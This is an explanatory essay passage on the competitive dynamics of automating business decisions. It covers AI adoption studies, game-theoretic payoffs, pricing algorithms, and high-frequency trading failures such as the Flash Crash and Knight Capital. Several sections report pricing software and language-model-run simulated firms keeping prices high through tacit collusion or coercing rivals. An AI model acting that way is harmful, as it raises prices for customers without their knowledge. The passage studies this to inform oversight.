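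An experiment with German firms comes closer to separating the channels, because it gave different firms different news. The preregistered plan, Menkhoff's *Firms' AI Adoption* (2024), was to tell one group about studies in which generative AI raised productivity, and another how many firms in its own industry used AI. *Belief Updating and AI Adoption* (Menkhoff 2025) reports that firms came to think more highly of AI's potential. Those that did were more likely to have adopted AI a year later, if the survey respondent had real authority over decisions. Unlike the Italian and European studies, which cover only firms' plans, this experiment provides evidence of what firms did.

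News about competitors also changed firms' prices and expectations. Firms that already used AI cut their prices when they learned how many others did, as one would expect if their lead was smaller than they had thought. These cuts pass some of the gain to customers, as in Baumol's account of innovation. Firms that hadn't yet adopted AI became more optimistic about their own business. They seem to have taken the news as a sign that AI could work for them too, since it should have made them more pessimistic if they had mainly feared losing customers to automated rivals.

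### Do early adopters pull ahead?

The usual way to measure what AI does for a firm is to compare adopters with similar firms that held out. In the two-firm model, that comparison gives

T − S = v + g + d.

A lone adopter's lead over its rival includes both the business the adopter won and the business the rival lost. The change when both firms adopt is P − R, or v − 2e, which can be negative even when that lead is large. A lone adopter out-earns its rival by between 13 and 25 in all five example markets, but in four of them both firms end up worse off once both have adopted. We therefore can't tell from evidence that adopters do better than other firms which game they are in.

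Companies that invested more in AI grew faster in the 2010s. In *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation*, Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) used CVs and job advertisements to measure how many AI specialists US listed companies employed between 2010 and 2018. A company whose AI investment grew by one standard deviation more than another's, a typical gap between firms, had 19.5% more growth in sales and 18.1% more in employment. The growth came two to three years after the investment. To check that companies weren't simply hiring AI staff because they were already succeeding, the researchers also compared firms that had long hired from universities strong in AI research with firms that hadn't, and found the same pattern.

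Columbia Business School's *Hiring Boost* (2020), which describes an earlier version of the study, says that these companies gained market share as well as sales. Industries that invested more in AI also grew as a whole, at least among listed companies, so the companies weren't simply taking business from one another. The growth came mainly from new products, and Babina and colleagues found no sign that AI cut costs or raised sales per worker. This pattern is closer to the race among Baumol's innovators than to trees competing for light. But larger firms gained the most and industries became more concentrated, so smaller competitors may still have lost out.

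This history is only a partial guide to automating decisions. The companies succeeded by hiring specialists who were scarce, so their rivals couldn't easily do the same. If a firm rents a ready-made AI system today, its competitors may rent the same one next month.

More recent studies also find gains, though modest ones. Aldasoro, Pal and colleagues, in *AI adoption, productivity and employment*, estimate from data on more than 12,000 European and US firms that adopting AI raises output per worker by 4% without reducing employment at those firms. Among Italian firms, *The economic impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) finds that adoption raises both productivity and profitability. The adopters also expect to raise their prices less than other firms do, so their customers may receive part of the benefit. Acharya, Shao and Xu (2026), in *AI and Productivity*, find that adopters later file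 more patents than non-adopters, and that the effect is not concentrated among large firms.

Interaksyon's *Early AI adopters saw drop in output before bouncing back* describes a study of US manufacturers between 2017 and 2021. Productivity fell at first in the factories that adopted AI early, partly because the technology disrupted established practices such as keeping inventories low, but these firms later outperformed others. A company that can't absorb a temporary drop in productivity would be wise to let a rival go first. If later adopters can avoid the drop by learning from the pioneers' mistakes, the advantage of going first is smaller than the pioneers' eventual success suggests.

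Only 37% of companies in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, reported that AI had affected their operating profit, and that share had stopped growing. AI may be doing little for the rest, or competition may have passed the gains on to customers. Managers may also be comparing profit with what it was before they adopted AI, rather than with what it would have been if they hadn't. In the pure Red Queen example, a firm that adopts AI along with its rival sees its profit fall from 100 to 98 and may conclude that AI was useless, but it would have earned 90 if only its rival had adopted.

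In software, a large increase in activity can lead to a much smaller increase in what reaches customers. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) reports research by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Downloads did not rise to match. The company described earlier that doubled its engineers' output may therefore not have doubled what its customers received.

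The gap between coding and releases probably has little to do with rivalry. People still have to test code and decide what to release, and AI may have sped up these steps less than coding. The gap between releases and downloads looks more like a Red Queen race. If users have time for only so many programs, companies that all release more software divide much the same attention among more products. A company that released no more than before could still lose users to the others. But some of the extra releases may have been programs few people wanted.

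### How quickly rivals respond

An early adopter keeps its lead only until its competitors respond. *The Red Queen effect* (Derfus, Maggitti and colleagues, 2008) studied more than 4,700 competitive moves in several industries. A firm's moves improved its performance, but they also led rivals to make more moves and act faster, which hurt the firm's performance. This is direct evidence of the mechanism Barnett and Hansen proposed for organisations, although the study predates modern AI and covers competitive moves in general.

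A lead is worth more the longer rivals take to catch up. Suppose automating customer service costs a firm 30 to set up and brings in business worth 10 a month until its rivals follow. If they take a year, the firm gains 90. If they take two months, it loses 10. Quick imitation also reduces how much a firm loses by lagging behind, so a fast race in which firms easily copy each other may put less pressure on each firm than a slow one in which nobody can catch the leader.

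According to *Research by Curt Grimm and Ken Smith*, from the University of Maryland's Smith School, the pace of competition has mixed effects on individual firms but strengthens industries as a whole.

According to a summary of later research by Queen's University's Smith School, a firm makes more moves, and more varied ones, when competitors start to crowd its position. When the crowding becomes extreme, further escalation stops helping, and the firm simplifies what it does and looks for a different position. A retailer might respond to a market full of automated shops by advertising that people choose its stock. That would be the chicken outcome, in which human control survives because it has become unusual. The retailer could do this only if it still employed people who can do the work.

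### What executives and AI developers say

Baumann and colleagues surveyed senior managers and asked AI users for their main reasons for using it. The published answers are lower labour costs, better core and secondary processes, a wider range of products, and support for research. Keeping up with competitors isn't among them, so we can't tell from the results how common that motive is.

Even a survey that asked about fear of falling behind would not show which game the firms are playing. An executive who says "we can't afford to be left behind" means that the firm would earn more by following its rivals than by holding out (P > S). That is true in a prisoner's dilemma, a stag hunt and a case of mutual gain. A more useful survey would ask whether the firm would keep people in charge if it were certain that its competitors would too.

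The reasons firms give for adopting AI may be poor explanations, even when they are sincere. In the Bureau of Economic Analysis study, early adopters' stated reasons did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

Companies that develop AI have gone further and asked for restraint. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported the call, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Amodei opposes a general pause, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) he proposed a law that would require risk assessments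 and outside testing, let the government block risky training, and impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one.

Firms' support for a binding rule is evidence against mutual gain, but it doesn't clearly show whether they face a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt. Firms in a stag hunt could rely on a promise they trusted, so a request for a law might suggest a prisoner's dilemma. But competition law may limit what AI companies can promise one another, in which case they would ask for a law in either game. Established companies might also want a law to protect their position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this charge when he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture".

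These statements are about developing AI, where the companies say they fear a danger that would affect them all. They are weak evidence about whether a supermarket regrets automating its prices. An AI developer could sincerely want to slow the race among AI developers while selling other companies the tools to compete in automating their decisions. The letter also came from employees, whose interests may differ from their employers'.

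### Why a promise proves little

Words are weak evidence for a more basic reason, which the game theorist Robert Aumann set out in 1990. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, describes Aumann's example, a stag hunt with these payoffs:

| The player's own payoff | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 9 | 0 |
| Player defects | 8 | 7 |

If the players can talk first, a player who means to cooperate will promise to, because cooperating is the better choice only if the other player does too. A player who means to defect will make the same promise, because defecting earns 8 against a cooperator but only 7 against another defector. Since both make the same promise, Aumann concluded that it carries no information.

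The argument applies to firms too. A firm that plans to hand over its decisions earns T if its rival keeps control and P if its rival hands over as well. The difference is

T − P = g + e.

Whenever there is business to win or a shared loss to avoid, a firm that intends to automate gains if its rival does not automate. In the stag hunt example, it would earn 95 instead of 86. It therefore has a reason to praise human control in public, but so does a firm that sincerely intends to keep human control.

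Aumann's logic is sound, since a defector would also promise to cooperate, but people don't entirely follow it. Charness had 252 people in Barcelona play for money, changing partners from round to round. In three versions of the stag hunt without messages, players cooperated 35% of the time. When one player in each pair could first send a written note stating their intended move, overall cooperation rose to 91%. Of these notes, 95% promised cooperation, and senders kept 94% of those promises.

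Charness then turned one of these games into a prisoner's dilemma just by raising the payoff for defecting alone from 80 to 120. Players still promised to cooperate 79% of the time, but they kept only about 10% of their promises. Their partners didn't believe them and rarely cooperated either.

These rates let us estimate roughly how strong the evidence from a promise is. Suppose two players are equally likely to be in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. Hearing one of them promise to cooperate raises the probability of a stag hunt only from 50% to about 55%, because promises are common in both games. Seeing the player promise and then cooperate raises it to about 92%. The exact figures don't carry over to companies, because they come from students playing for small sums. But we still learn far more when a company keeps a promise to its own disadvantage than when it makes one.

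Other experiments have found promises less reliable, even in a stag hunt. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) let both players send messages at the same time and concluded that such agreements are as fragile as Aumann had argued. Charness reports that 81% of their messages promised cooperation, but players cooperated only 42% of the time, compared with 19% without messages. When Charness ran the game with the same payoffs but let only one player send a written note, cooperation reached 90%, so the form of communication may matter a great deal.

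The timing of a message matters too. In another of Charness's treatments, senders chose their move before writing the note, and their partners knew it. Cooperation fell to 47%, which was not significantly different from the rate without messages under a strict statistical test. Schlag and Vida (2015) also distinguish talk about plans from talk about past actions, and their theory supports the intuition that only talk about plans helps in Aumann's game. A retailer that promises to keep people in charge of its prices while it is still deciding whether to buy the software is talking about its plans. If it has already signed the contract and let its pricing staff go, its rivals have much less reason to believe the promise.

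## The case of pricing algorithms

Prices are better evidence than companies' promises because they are public. Researchers can use a shop's price changes to infer whether software sets its prices, then check what happened to its profit margins and its rivals.

### What the software does and what the firm gives up

A pricing algorithm is a formula that turns information such as costs, recent sales and competitors' prices into a price. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes one that the Danish company a2i Systems built for petrol stations. It collects data on prices, sales, traffic and weather, and learns how these affect results such as sales. It then sets the price that best meets the owner's goal, and repeats the process. The owner can change the goal or set a minimum price, but one software supplier says that 80% to 90% of station owners keep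 the default settings.

A firm that uses such a program commits to the formula's response to rivals' prices until someone updates the formula, which usually happens much less often than the formula updates the price. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) mentions two Amazon booksellers whose formulas drove up each other's prices. One always charged 0.9983 times its rival's price, while the rival charged 1.270589 times the first seller's price. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and the book reached nearly $24 million. From a starting price of $50, that would take about 55 rounds, and a person who looked at any of the later prices would have seen the mistake.

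### Why a fast response raises prices

Commitment can also be profitable, because it changes what rivals do. Suppose two online shops sell similar allergy pills that cost them nothing. A shop that charges $p while its rival charges $r sells 60 − 5p + 4r packets a week, so its most profitable price is 6 + 0.4r dollars. If both shops set their prices at the same time, each charges $10 and earns $500 a week.

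Now suppose one shop buys software that resets its price to 6 + 0.4r almost at once, while the other still changes its prices only on Sundays. If the slow shop cuts its price by a dollar, the fast one cuts by 40 cents before many customers have switched. If the slow shop raises its price by a dollar, the fast one goes up by 40 cents. Price cuts therefore win the slow shop fewer customers than before, and price rises lose it fewer. It now maximises

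p(60 − 5p + 4(6 + 0.4p)) = p(84 − 3.4p),

which gives a price of $12.35. The fast shop charges $10.94. The slow shop earns $519 and the fast one $599, so both gain and their customers pay more, although the shops have agreed nothing. The fast shop even looks like the competitive one, because it is cheaper.

If the slow shop bought equally fast software of the same kind, both would be back at $10 and $500. As in chicken, each shop does best by being different from its rival. But here the firm that keeps control gains $19 by being left behind, whereas in chicken it loses, so the lag loss is negative. Brown and MacKay conclude that firms will choose different speeds. They also show that if both firms commit to formulas that depend on each other's price, prices can rise even when the firms are equally fast, in some cases to the level a cartel would choose.

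A study recorded the hourly prices of allergy medicines at their five largest online sellers in the United States from April 2018 to October 2019. Two retailers could change a price within the hour, one changed prices once a day, and two changed them early on Sunday mornings. When one of the weekly retailers changed a price, the two fastest made 13% and 34% more changes than usual to the same product over the next three days. For identical products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

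Brown and MacKay estimate that prices were 5% and profits 10% higher than they would have been if all five retailers had set their prices at the same time. These figures come from a model fitted to the data, since nobody could observe the same market without the software. The retailers may also differ in ways other than speed. For instance, the slow ones may have customers who care less about price. But retailers can easily buy faster software. MacKay and Brown noted in a letter to Britain's competition authority that in March 2021 one supplier charged $249 a month for software that reacted within 90 seconds and $79 for hourly updates.

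A fast firm may be able to push prices much higher if it also commits to its formula for a long time. In the model in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025), the fast firm picks a high target price for its rival. If the rival charges less, the fast firm's software undercuts it before it can react, so the rival earns most by charging the target. The fast firm can then earn more than its share of a cartel's profits, and customers can end up worse off than under a cartel. This works even if the rival doesn't know about the software. A rival that tries small price changes and keeps the profitable ones will find that cuts never win many customers.

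### German petrol stations

The most detailed evidence from a real market comes from Germany, where petrol stations must report every price change to the authorities immediately. Assad and colleagues calculated the margins of 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018 by subtracting taxes and the wholesale price from their retail prices.

Assad and colleagues didn't know which German gas stations had bought pricing software, so they looked for sudden changes in how often a station changed its price, by how much, and how quickly it responded to a rival. Stations whose habits changed went, on average, from six price changes a day to nine, and their response time fell from 64 minutes to 54. The study counted a station as an adopter if at least two of the three habits changed within four weeks of each other, which gave 3,323 adopters. More than half of them changed in the spring or summer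 of 2017, about when a trade magazine reported that such software had become available in Germany.

Comparing stations that bought the software with those that did not could be misleading, because a station might buy it when its local market is changing anyway. The researchers therefore predicted each station's adoption from the share of its brand's other stations that had adopted. A head office that supports new technology makes adoption cheaper for all its stations, and its support has little to do with any one station's local market.

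| Stations in the postcode | Who adopted | Change in average margin |
|---|---|---|
| One | That station | No significant change |
| Two or more | The station measured | Up 0.9 cents a litre (11%) |
| Two | One of them | No significant change |
| Two | Both | Up 3.2 cents a litre (38%) |

Stations without a local competitor gained nothing on average, which suggests that the software raised margins by weakening competition rather than by predicting demand or costs better. Price movements support this. When two rival stations had both adopted the software, each was 18 percentage points more likely to match the other's price cut within five minutes, but no more likely to match a price rise. The more expensive station used to undercut the cheaper one on about one day in ten, but this almost stopped after both adopted the software.

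Economists call this tacit collusion. Firms keep prices high without any agreement because each has learned that cutting its price gains it nothing. Competition law in most countries does not forbid it. The learning seems to have taken time, since margins did not clearly rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. If the software had simply been bad at competing, margins would probably have been high from the start.

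Both stations adopted in only about 100 of the nearly 1,300 two-station postcodes, so the 38% is imprecise, and the true increase could plausibly be anything from about 1 cent to 5.5 cents a litre. Nobody outside the companies knows which programs the stations used, or whether neighbours used the same one, and a2i told the researchers that it had never been active in Germany. However, according to Clark and Ershov (2023) in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, a later version of the study that used four habits instead of three found a similar increase, of almost 40%, in small markets where every station adopted. The published version, by Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), found that margins in three-station markets also rose only if all three stations adopted.

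### What the petrol margins imply for the payoffs

In a postcode with two stations, average margins were about 8.4 cents a litre if neither station adopted a pricing algorithm, about the same if one did, and 11.6 cents if both did. A station's own margin also didn't change significantly when only its rival adopted. So R, T and S were all roughly 8.4, and P was 11.6.

Both owners therefore prefer that both automate pricing, which makes this a case of mutual gain, but neither earns a higher margin by going first. It resembles a reversed stag hunt, in which automating raises margins only if the other firm automates too. An owner certain that the rival would keep setting prices by hand would have no reason to automate except to save work. Yet 390 of the postcodes had one adopter and never a second. The adopters may have valued the saved work, hoped that the rival would follow, or accepted what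 head office offered.

Assad and colleagues had no data on sales, so they could measure margins but not profits. But leaving aside the cost of the software, each station would have to lose more than a quarter of its sales before the higher margin reduced its profit. Drivers paid about 4 cents a litre more where both stations adopted the software, which adds about €2 to the cost of filling a 50-litre tank.

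The petrol data don't fit the theory that one fast firm can raise everyone's prices alone, but Brown and MacKay cite another study of petrol retailers that does. Byrne and colleagues found that differences in speed raised prices after a legal settlement stopped one company from quickly seeing and answering its rivals' prices. How much one firm's software can raise prices alone may depend on the program and on how easily customers switch.

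### A laboratory test in which people could refuse

The German stations that adopted pricing algorithms may have been the ones with the most to gain from them. In the experiment described earlier, Normann and colleagues could observe people deciding whether to adopt one. Pairs of sellers competed for 60 buyers over five long games, and the researchers shuffled the pairs before each game. Two groups could use an algorithm, while a third group of 100 people always set their own prices.

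The algorithm had learned to price by playing against other algorithms, without being told to collude. It starts at 4, the price that earns two sellers the most. If the other seller undercuts it, it drops to 1 and stays there until both sellers have charged 1 in the same round, then returns to 4. Two copies of it charge 4 in every round. A person playing against one copy can do no better than to charge 4 as well. Participants practised against the algorithm, and those who could use it also saw how much it had earned in an earlier experiment.

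The researchers expected the algorithm to raise prices, but it did so only in the first game, and only for the group that could hand pricing decisions over to it completely.

| Group | Average price, first game | Average price, last game | Average profit per round, last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| People set every price | 2.5 | 3.1 | 94 |
| Could hand over completely | 3.2 | 2.7 | 82 |
| Could take suggestions | 2.1 | 2.2 | 67 |

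Each seller serves 30 buyers on average, so the prices determine the profits. By the last game, the offer of the algorithm had left sellers worse off and buyers better off.

Undercutting was the main cause in the group that could hand pricing over completely. About half the pairs there had one person and one algorithm, and in about a third of these the person repeatedly undercut the algorithm. The person charged 3 while the algorithm charged 4, took all the buyers and earned 180. In the next round both charged 1 and earned 30 each, after which the algorithm went back to 4 and the person undercut it again. The person averaged 105 a round, less than the 120 from always charging 4, and the opponent who had trusted the algorithm averaged only 15. Normann and colleagues think these participants understood the game and were willing to give up money to beat the other seller. Many of the sellers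 they undercut would have earned more in a market without algorithms, which helps to explain why people used the algorithm less as they gained experience.

People who could override the algorithm did so at the wrong moments. When it suggested a price of 1, they charged more between 32% and 43% of the time, presumably because 1 looked like a bad deal. But the algorithm would suggest 4 again only after both sellers had charged 1, so overriding it kept prices low, in one case for 21 rounds. People without an algorithm gradually learned to keep prices high together.

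Human intervention therefore protected buyers, though nobody intervened for their sake. If people had faithfully followed the algorithm's suggestions, buyers would have paid the highest price they were willing to pay.

The average profits also show which game the sellers were in:

| Group | Neither uses it (R) | Uses it alone (T) | Both use it (P) | Goes without it alone (S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
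| Could hand over completely | 50 | 57 | 120 | 95 |
| Could take suggestions | 70 | 61 | 69 | 61 |

Sellers who could hand pricing over to the algorithm completely earned more by using it whatever their opponent did, and both sellers earned the most when both used it. Sellers who could take the algorithm's suggestions earned more by matching their opponent's choice of whether to use it, and pairs without the algorithm earned slightly more than pairs with it. The second group's earnings narrowly meet the definition of a stag hunt, but the difference between the pairs is tiny and few pairs went without the algorithm.

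The figure of 50 probably underestimates what two firms earn when both keep control, because it comes from people who had refused the algorithm and often began by testing whether their opponent had done the same. Sellers who were never offered the algorithm earned about 83 a round over the five games. If 83 is used instead of 50, a seller would lose by handing over control alone and gain by handing it over after a rival had. This is the same pattern as at the petrol stations, with an added penalty for going first.

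Evidence from both petrol stations and the laboratory shows that prices are high when every seller leaves pricing entirely to software, and much less reliably high when one doesn't. The two settings differ in how often sellers delegate completely. Most station owners seem to leave their software alone, and a station manager has less reason than a student playing for about €19 to sacrifice profit for the pleasure of beating a rival. The experiment may therefore understate the danger to customers in markets where firms rarely intervene.

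### Markets that mix people and AI

If one person in a market can bring prices down, human control at a single firm protects every firm's customers. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan, 2025) examines how far one person can do this. In its model, N sellers compete over many rounds, and the seller with the lowest price gets every customer. Prices run from 0, the competitive level, to 1. At first, AI agents set all the prices, each using a strategy it couldn't improve on given the others' strategies. Then one seller goes back to pricing by hand, using a simple method that in the long run earns at least about as much as the best fixed price would have.

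If that seller had been earning no more than the median profit, the average market price afterwards is at most

(ln N + 1)/N.

This limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with a hundred. It falls because a seller pricing by hand wins a sizable share of the market's earnings, however many sellers there are. The seller can't earn more by hand than it did with its AI agent, since otherwise the agent's strategy could have been improved. With many sellers, it earned little with the agent, so the whole market must now earn little too. If M sellers price by hand, the limit is M/e^(M−1), whichever sellers they are. The price is at most 0.41 when three sellers price by hand, and at most 0.09 when five do.

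The protection disappears if the AI agents can detect which sellers have gone back to human pricing and adapt. Prices can then stay high however many sellers there are. This helps to explain why one human seller ruins collusion in this model, while in Brown and MacKay's 2025 model a seller without an algorithm is forced to go along with high prices. The AI agents in this model had prepared for a market of other AI agents, as had Normann and colleagues' algorithm, whereas the algorithm in Brown and MacKay's model is built for the rival it faces. Software that learned from experience with human rivals might do better for its owner.

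*Strategic AI in Cournot Markets*, by Deshpande and Jacobson (2026), tests what happens when only the largest firms have to compete. Language models ran simulated firms, choosing how much to produce and invest without information about who their competitors were. The price fell as total output rose. With two equal firms, prices averaged between 10% and more than 80% above the competitive benchmark, the level at which neither firm could gain by changing its own decisions. With five firms of different sizes, they averaged 12% to 32% above it. The four larger firms held back output, while the smallest, with 5% of the market, produced more than its benchmark and earned more than twice its benchmark profit.

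The researchers then replaced the largest firm's model with a program that always chose the most profitable response to the others' latest output, and prices fell. When they replaced the two largest firms' models, which together controlled 60% of the market, prices came close to the benchmark, and the remaining AI firms moved towards competitive output without anyone constraining them. Competition returned in this simulation because of how the large firms competed, and it didn't require a person to make their decisions. The result is promising, but it rests on only three runs of each version with GPT-4, a model that is now several generations old. A regulator of real firms would also have to work out what their most profitable response was.

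### Which game the evidence fits

None of this evidence shows firms trapped in automated pricing that they would pay to escape. The laboratory sellers are a partial exception, because they would have earned more if nobody had offered them the algorithm. For petrol stations with one close rival, the evidence best fits mutual gain, though each station gains only if the other automates too. Their customers would have reason to welcome a rule that kept people in charge of prices, but the stations would not. For online retailers that update prices at different speeds, the best account is a game similar to chicken in which even the slow firm profits.

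Pricing may be a poor guide to other decisions. The higher margins came from software reacting to rivals' prices within minutes, which it could do only because those prices were public. A firm can't see how its competitors screen job applicants or approve invoices, and would gain nothing by matching them within five minutes. Automating those decisions gives firms no similar way to charge customers more, so it wouldn't produce the large joint gain that makes P exceed R in the petrol data. Each firm's payoff would then depend on its savings from automation, its own errors, and the business it wins or loses by being faster or cheaper than its rivals.

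A bad petrol price also costs little and lasts a few hours. The pricing studies measure changes in margins and prices. They provide almost no evidence about decisions whose errors are rare, expensive and slow to appear, which are the decisions where human oversight matters most.

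## The case of high-speed trading

In the 1990s, people on trading floors and at desks still handled most financial trades. Today computers handle almost all trades in most major markets, and firms compete to trade millionths of a second faster. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react, so nobody can approve each trade.

Automation has made trading much cheaper for investors, but most of this improvement seems to have come before the late 2000s, according to Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021) in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*. Firms have kept paying for more speed since then.

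### How a microsecond wins the whole prize

A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and sell the same security and earns the gap between its two prices. For example, it might offer to buy shares in a US stock market index fund at $99.99 and sell them at $100.01.

1. In Chicago, the price of futures contracts on the same stock index jumps. The fund's shares are now worth $100.05.
2. The market maker's offer to sell at $100.01 is now out of date, or stale. Its computer sends the exchange a message to cancel the offer.
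3. Other firms' computers have seen the same jump, and they send orders to buy at $100.01.
4. The exchange processes these messages one at a time, in order of arrival. If a buy order is first, that firm can take all the shares on offer and make 4 cents on each. The other buyers get nothing, and the market maker's cancellation fails.

In latency arbitrage, or sniping, firms race to trade at a market maker's outdated price before the market maker can cancel it. A firm that arrives a microsecond late earns no more than one that arrives an hour late, and the winner doesn't need to know anything the others don't. If a market maker and nine snipers are equally fast, the market maker's cancellation arrives first only one time in ten. Market makers cover their losses by widening the gap between their buying and selling prices, so ordinary investors pay more to trade.

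Budish, Cramton and Shim (2015), in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, studied this kind of arbitrage between stock-index futures in Chicago and a fund in New York that tracks the same index. From 2005 to 2011, the median duration of an opportunity fell from 97 milliseconds to 7, but the median profit per unit traded barely changed. Competition had made the opportunities harder to capture without making them less profitable. They estimated that this trade was worth about $75 million a year.

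They describe investment in speed as a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two equally fast firms share prizes worth 100 a year, and faster equipment costs 30. If neither buys it, each earns 50. If only one does, it earns 70 and the other earns nothing. If both do, they share the prizes again and earn 20 each. In the two-firm model, this is a pure Red Queen race, with v at −30 and no common loss. Both g and d are 50, because one firm gains what the other loses.

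New firms can also join the race. Three fast firms together spend 90 of the 100 on equipment, so each earns about 3. A fourth would make them all lose money.

An agreement to stay slow would save the firms this money, but it wouldn't help investors. Somebody would still pick off the stale quotes, and market makers would still charge for the risk.

### How often firms race, and what it costs

Ordinary trading records leave out orders that failed, so researchers couldn't see who had lost a race. Aquilina and colleagues used records of every message between traders and the London Stock Exchange, including failed orders, for the 350 largest listed UK companies on 43 trading days in 2015. Aquilina's team counted a race when at least two participants tried to trade or cancel an order at the same price at almost the same time, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

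The average company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest UK shares, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most commonly by 5 to 10. In about 4% of races, the first loser's message had reached the exchange before the winner's, but small random delays inside the exchange's computers reversed the order. Races took up 0.043 seconds of each company's trading day but accounted for 22% of trading by value. Chance alone would have brought two such messages together only a few times a day.

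The average race was worth about £2, and about one in five lost money. Six firms won 82% of the races. Four of the six were mainly snipers, and in races they took five times as much liquidity as they provided.

For each £1 million that investors trade outside these races, sniping costs them about £53. That is negligible for a household, but large investors' trading costs are so low that eliminating sniping would cut them by 17%, Aquilina and colleagues estimate. They estimate that sniping is worth about $5 billion a year across the world's stock markets, with a range of $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion. These totals are rough because they are extrapolated from nine weeks on one exchange, and they exclude bonds, currencies and other markets where firms race.

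### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Besides the small, steady cost of sniping, automated trading can cause sudden damage, as it did on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered in little more than half an hour. *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the official account by two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC).

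At 2:32 p.m. in New York, on an already volatile day, a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought many of the contracts at first, but these firms rarely hold a position for long. Their resales added to the volume, which made the program sell faster.

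The program sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes. By 2:45:28, standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. Duffy (2010), testifying for the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures trade, described a fall of 12.75 index points, or more than 1%, in about half a second. The fall triggered an automatic five-second pause in trading.

Five seconds is too short for a manager to work out what is happening, but new orders arrived in that time. The futures price then steadied and began to recover. Many individual shares and funds kept falling, though, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40. Most prices were back to normal by 3:08.

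Kirilenko and colleagues examined records of every account that traded these futures. High-frequency traders behaved much as they had on the previous three days, so the crash didn't require their programs to malfunction. They and the other short-term intermediaries never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, far too few to absorb a sale of 75,000.

The selling program may not have been the only cause. According to Encyclopedia.pub, US prosecutors charged the trader Navinder Sarao in 2015 with fraud and manipulation, including placing deceptive orders in the same futures just before the crash.

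The mutual fund company could probably have limited its part in the crash. Its program ran for 13 minutes before the pause, long enough for a person watching the price to stop it. Even in this market, some of the most important decisions are slow enough for human oversight.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US shares, had a similar chance to intervene on 1 August 2012. Its staff were watching and tried to stop the problem, but they made it worse. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) gives this sequence:

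- In 2003 Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers.
- In 2005 it moved the part of the code that counted how many shares an order had already traded. Nobody tested whether Power Peg would still know when to stop.
- In late July 2012 a technician installed new software on seven of eight servers and missed the last one. The new software reused the signal that had once activated Power Peg. Nobody checked the installation.
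- From 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.
- When the market opened at 9:30, customers' orders activated Power Peg on the eighth server. It sent new orders continuously, even after the originals had been filled.
- Staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven healthy servers, which activated Power Peg on those too.

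In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. It bought $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and sold $3.15 billion of shares short, losing more than $460 million.

Senior staff had noticed when the market opened that a large position was building in one account. They had the authority to act, but they didn't know the cause and had very little time to find it. Their monitoring screen fell behind during heavy trading and didn't show the limits on each account.

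The account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected it to a system that could block orders. Knight's unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so a working limit could have stopped the orders almost immediately. No person could have diagnosed the fault that quickly. For decisions made at this speed, people have to do most of their oversight in advance, by setting limits and testing that they work.

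A second technician could also have prevented the loss by checking the installation, according to the SEC. Knight had received a warning ten months earlier, when one of its trading desks used test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that fault but did not broadly review its other controls.

The SEC blamed missing procedures, but competition may also have played a part. Knight installed the software for a New York Stock Exchange programme that opened on 1 August, less than a month after the SEC had approved it, and a broker that wasn't ready could have lost orders to its rivals. Still, a second check would hardly have delayed the launch.

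### Limits and off switches

When Knight failed, it was already subject to the market access rule, which was meant to prevent such failures. The SEC adopted it in November 2010, and most of it took effect the following July. The rule requires brokers to use automatic controls that block apparently mistaken orders and orders above preset credit or capital limits. Brokers must review these controls regularly, and their chief executives must certify them each year.

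Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that they complied with the rule, but the review mostly confirmed that existing controls worked and did not cover what would happen if the order system itself failed. Knight agreed to pay $12 million, a small sum beside its $460 million loss, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. A company that ignores the risk of such a loss is unlikely to respond much to the threat of a fine, so inspections before an accident probably matter more.

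Exchanges can apply their own limits to every trader. The CFTC noted after the Flash Crash that two large futures exchanges already rejected orders that were too big or too far from the current price. US stock exchanges later added pauses and price bands for individual shares. These did not prevent disorderly trading on the morning of 24 August 2015, when the prices of many funds diverged from the value of the shares they held.

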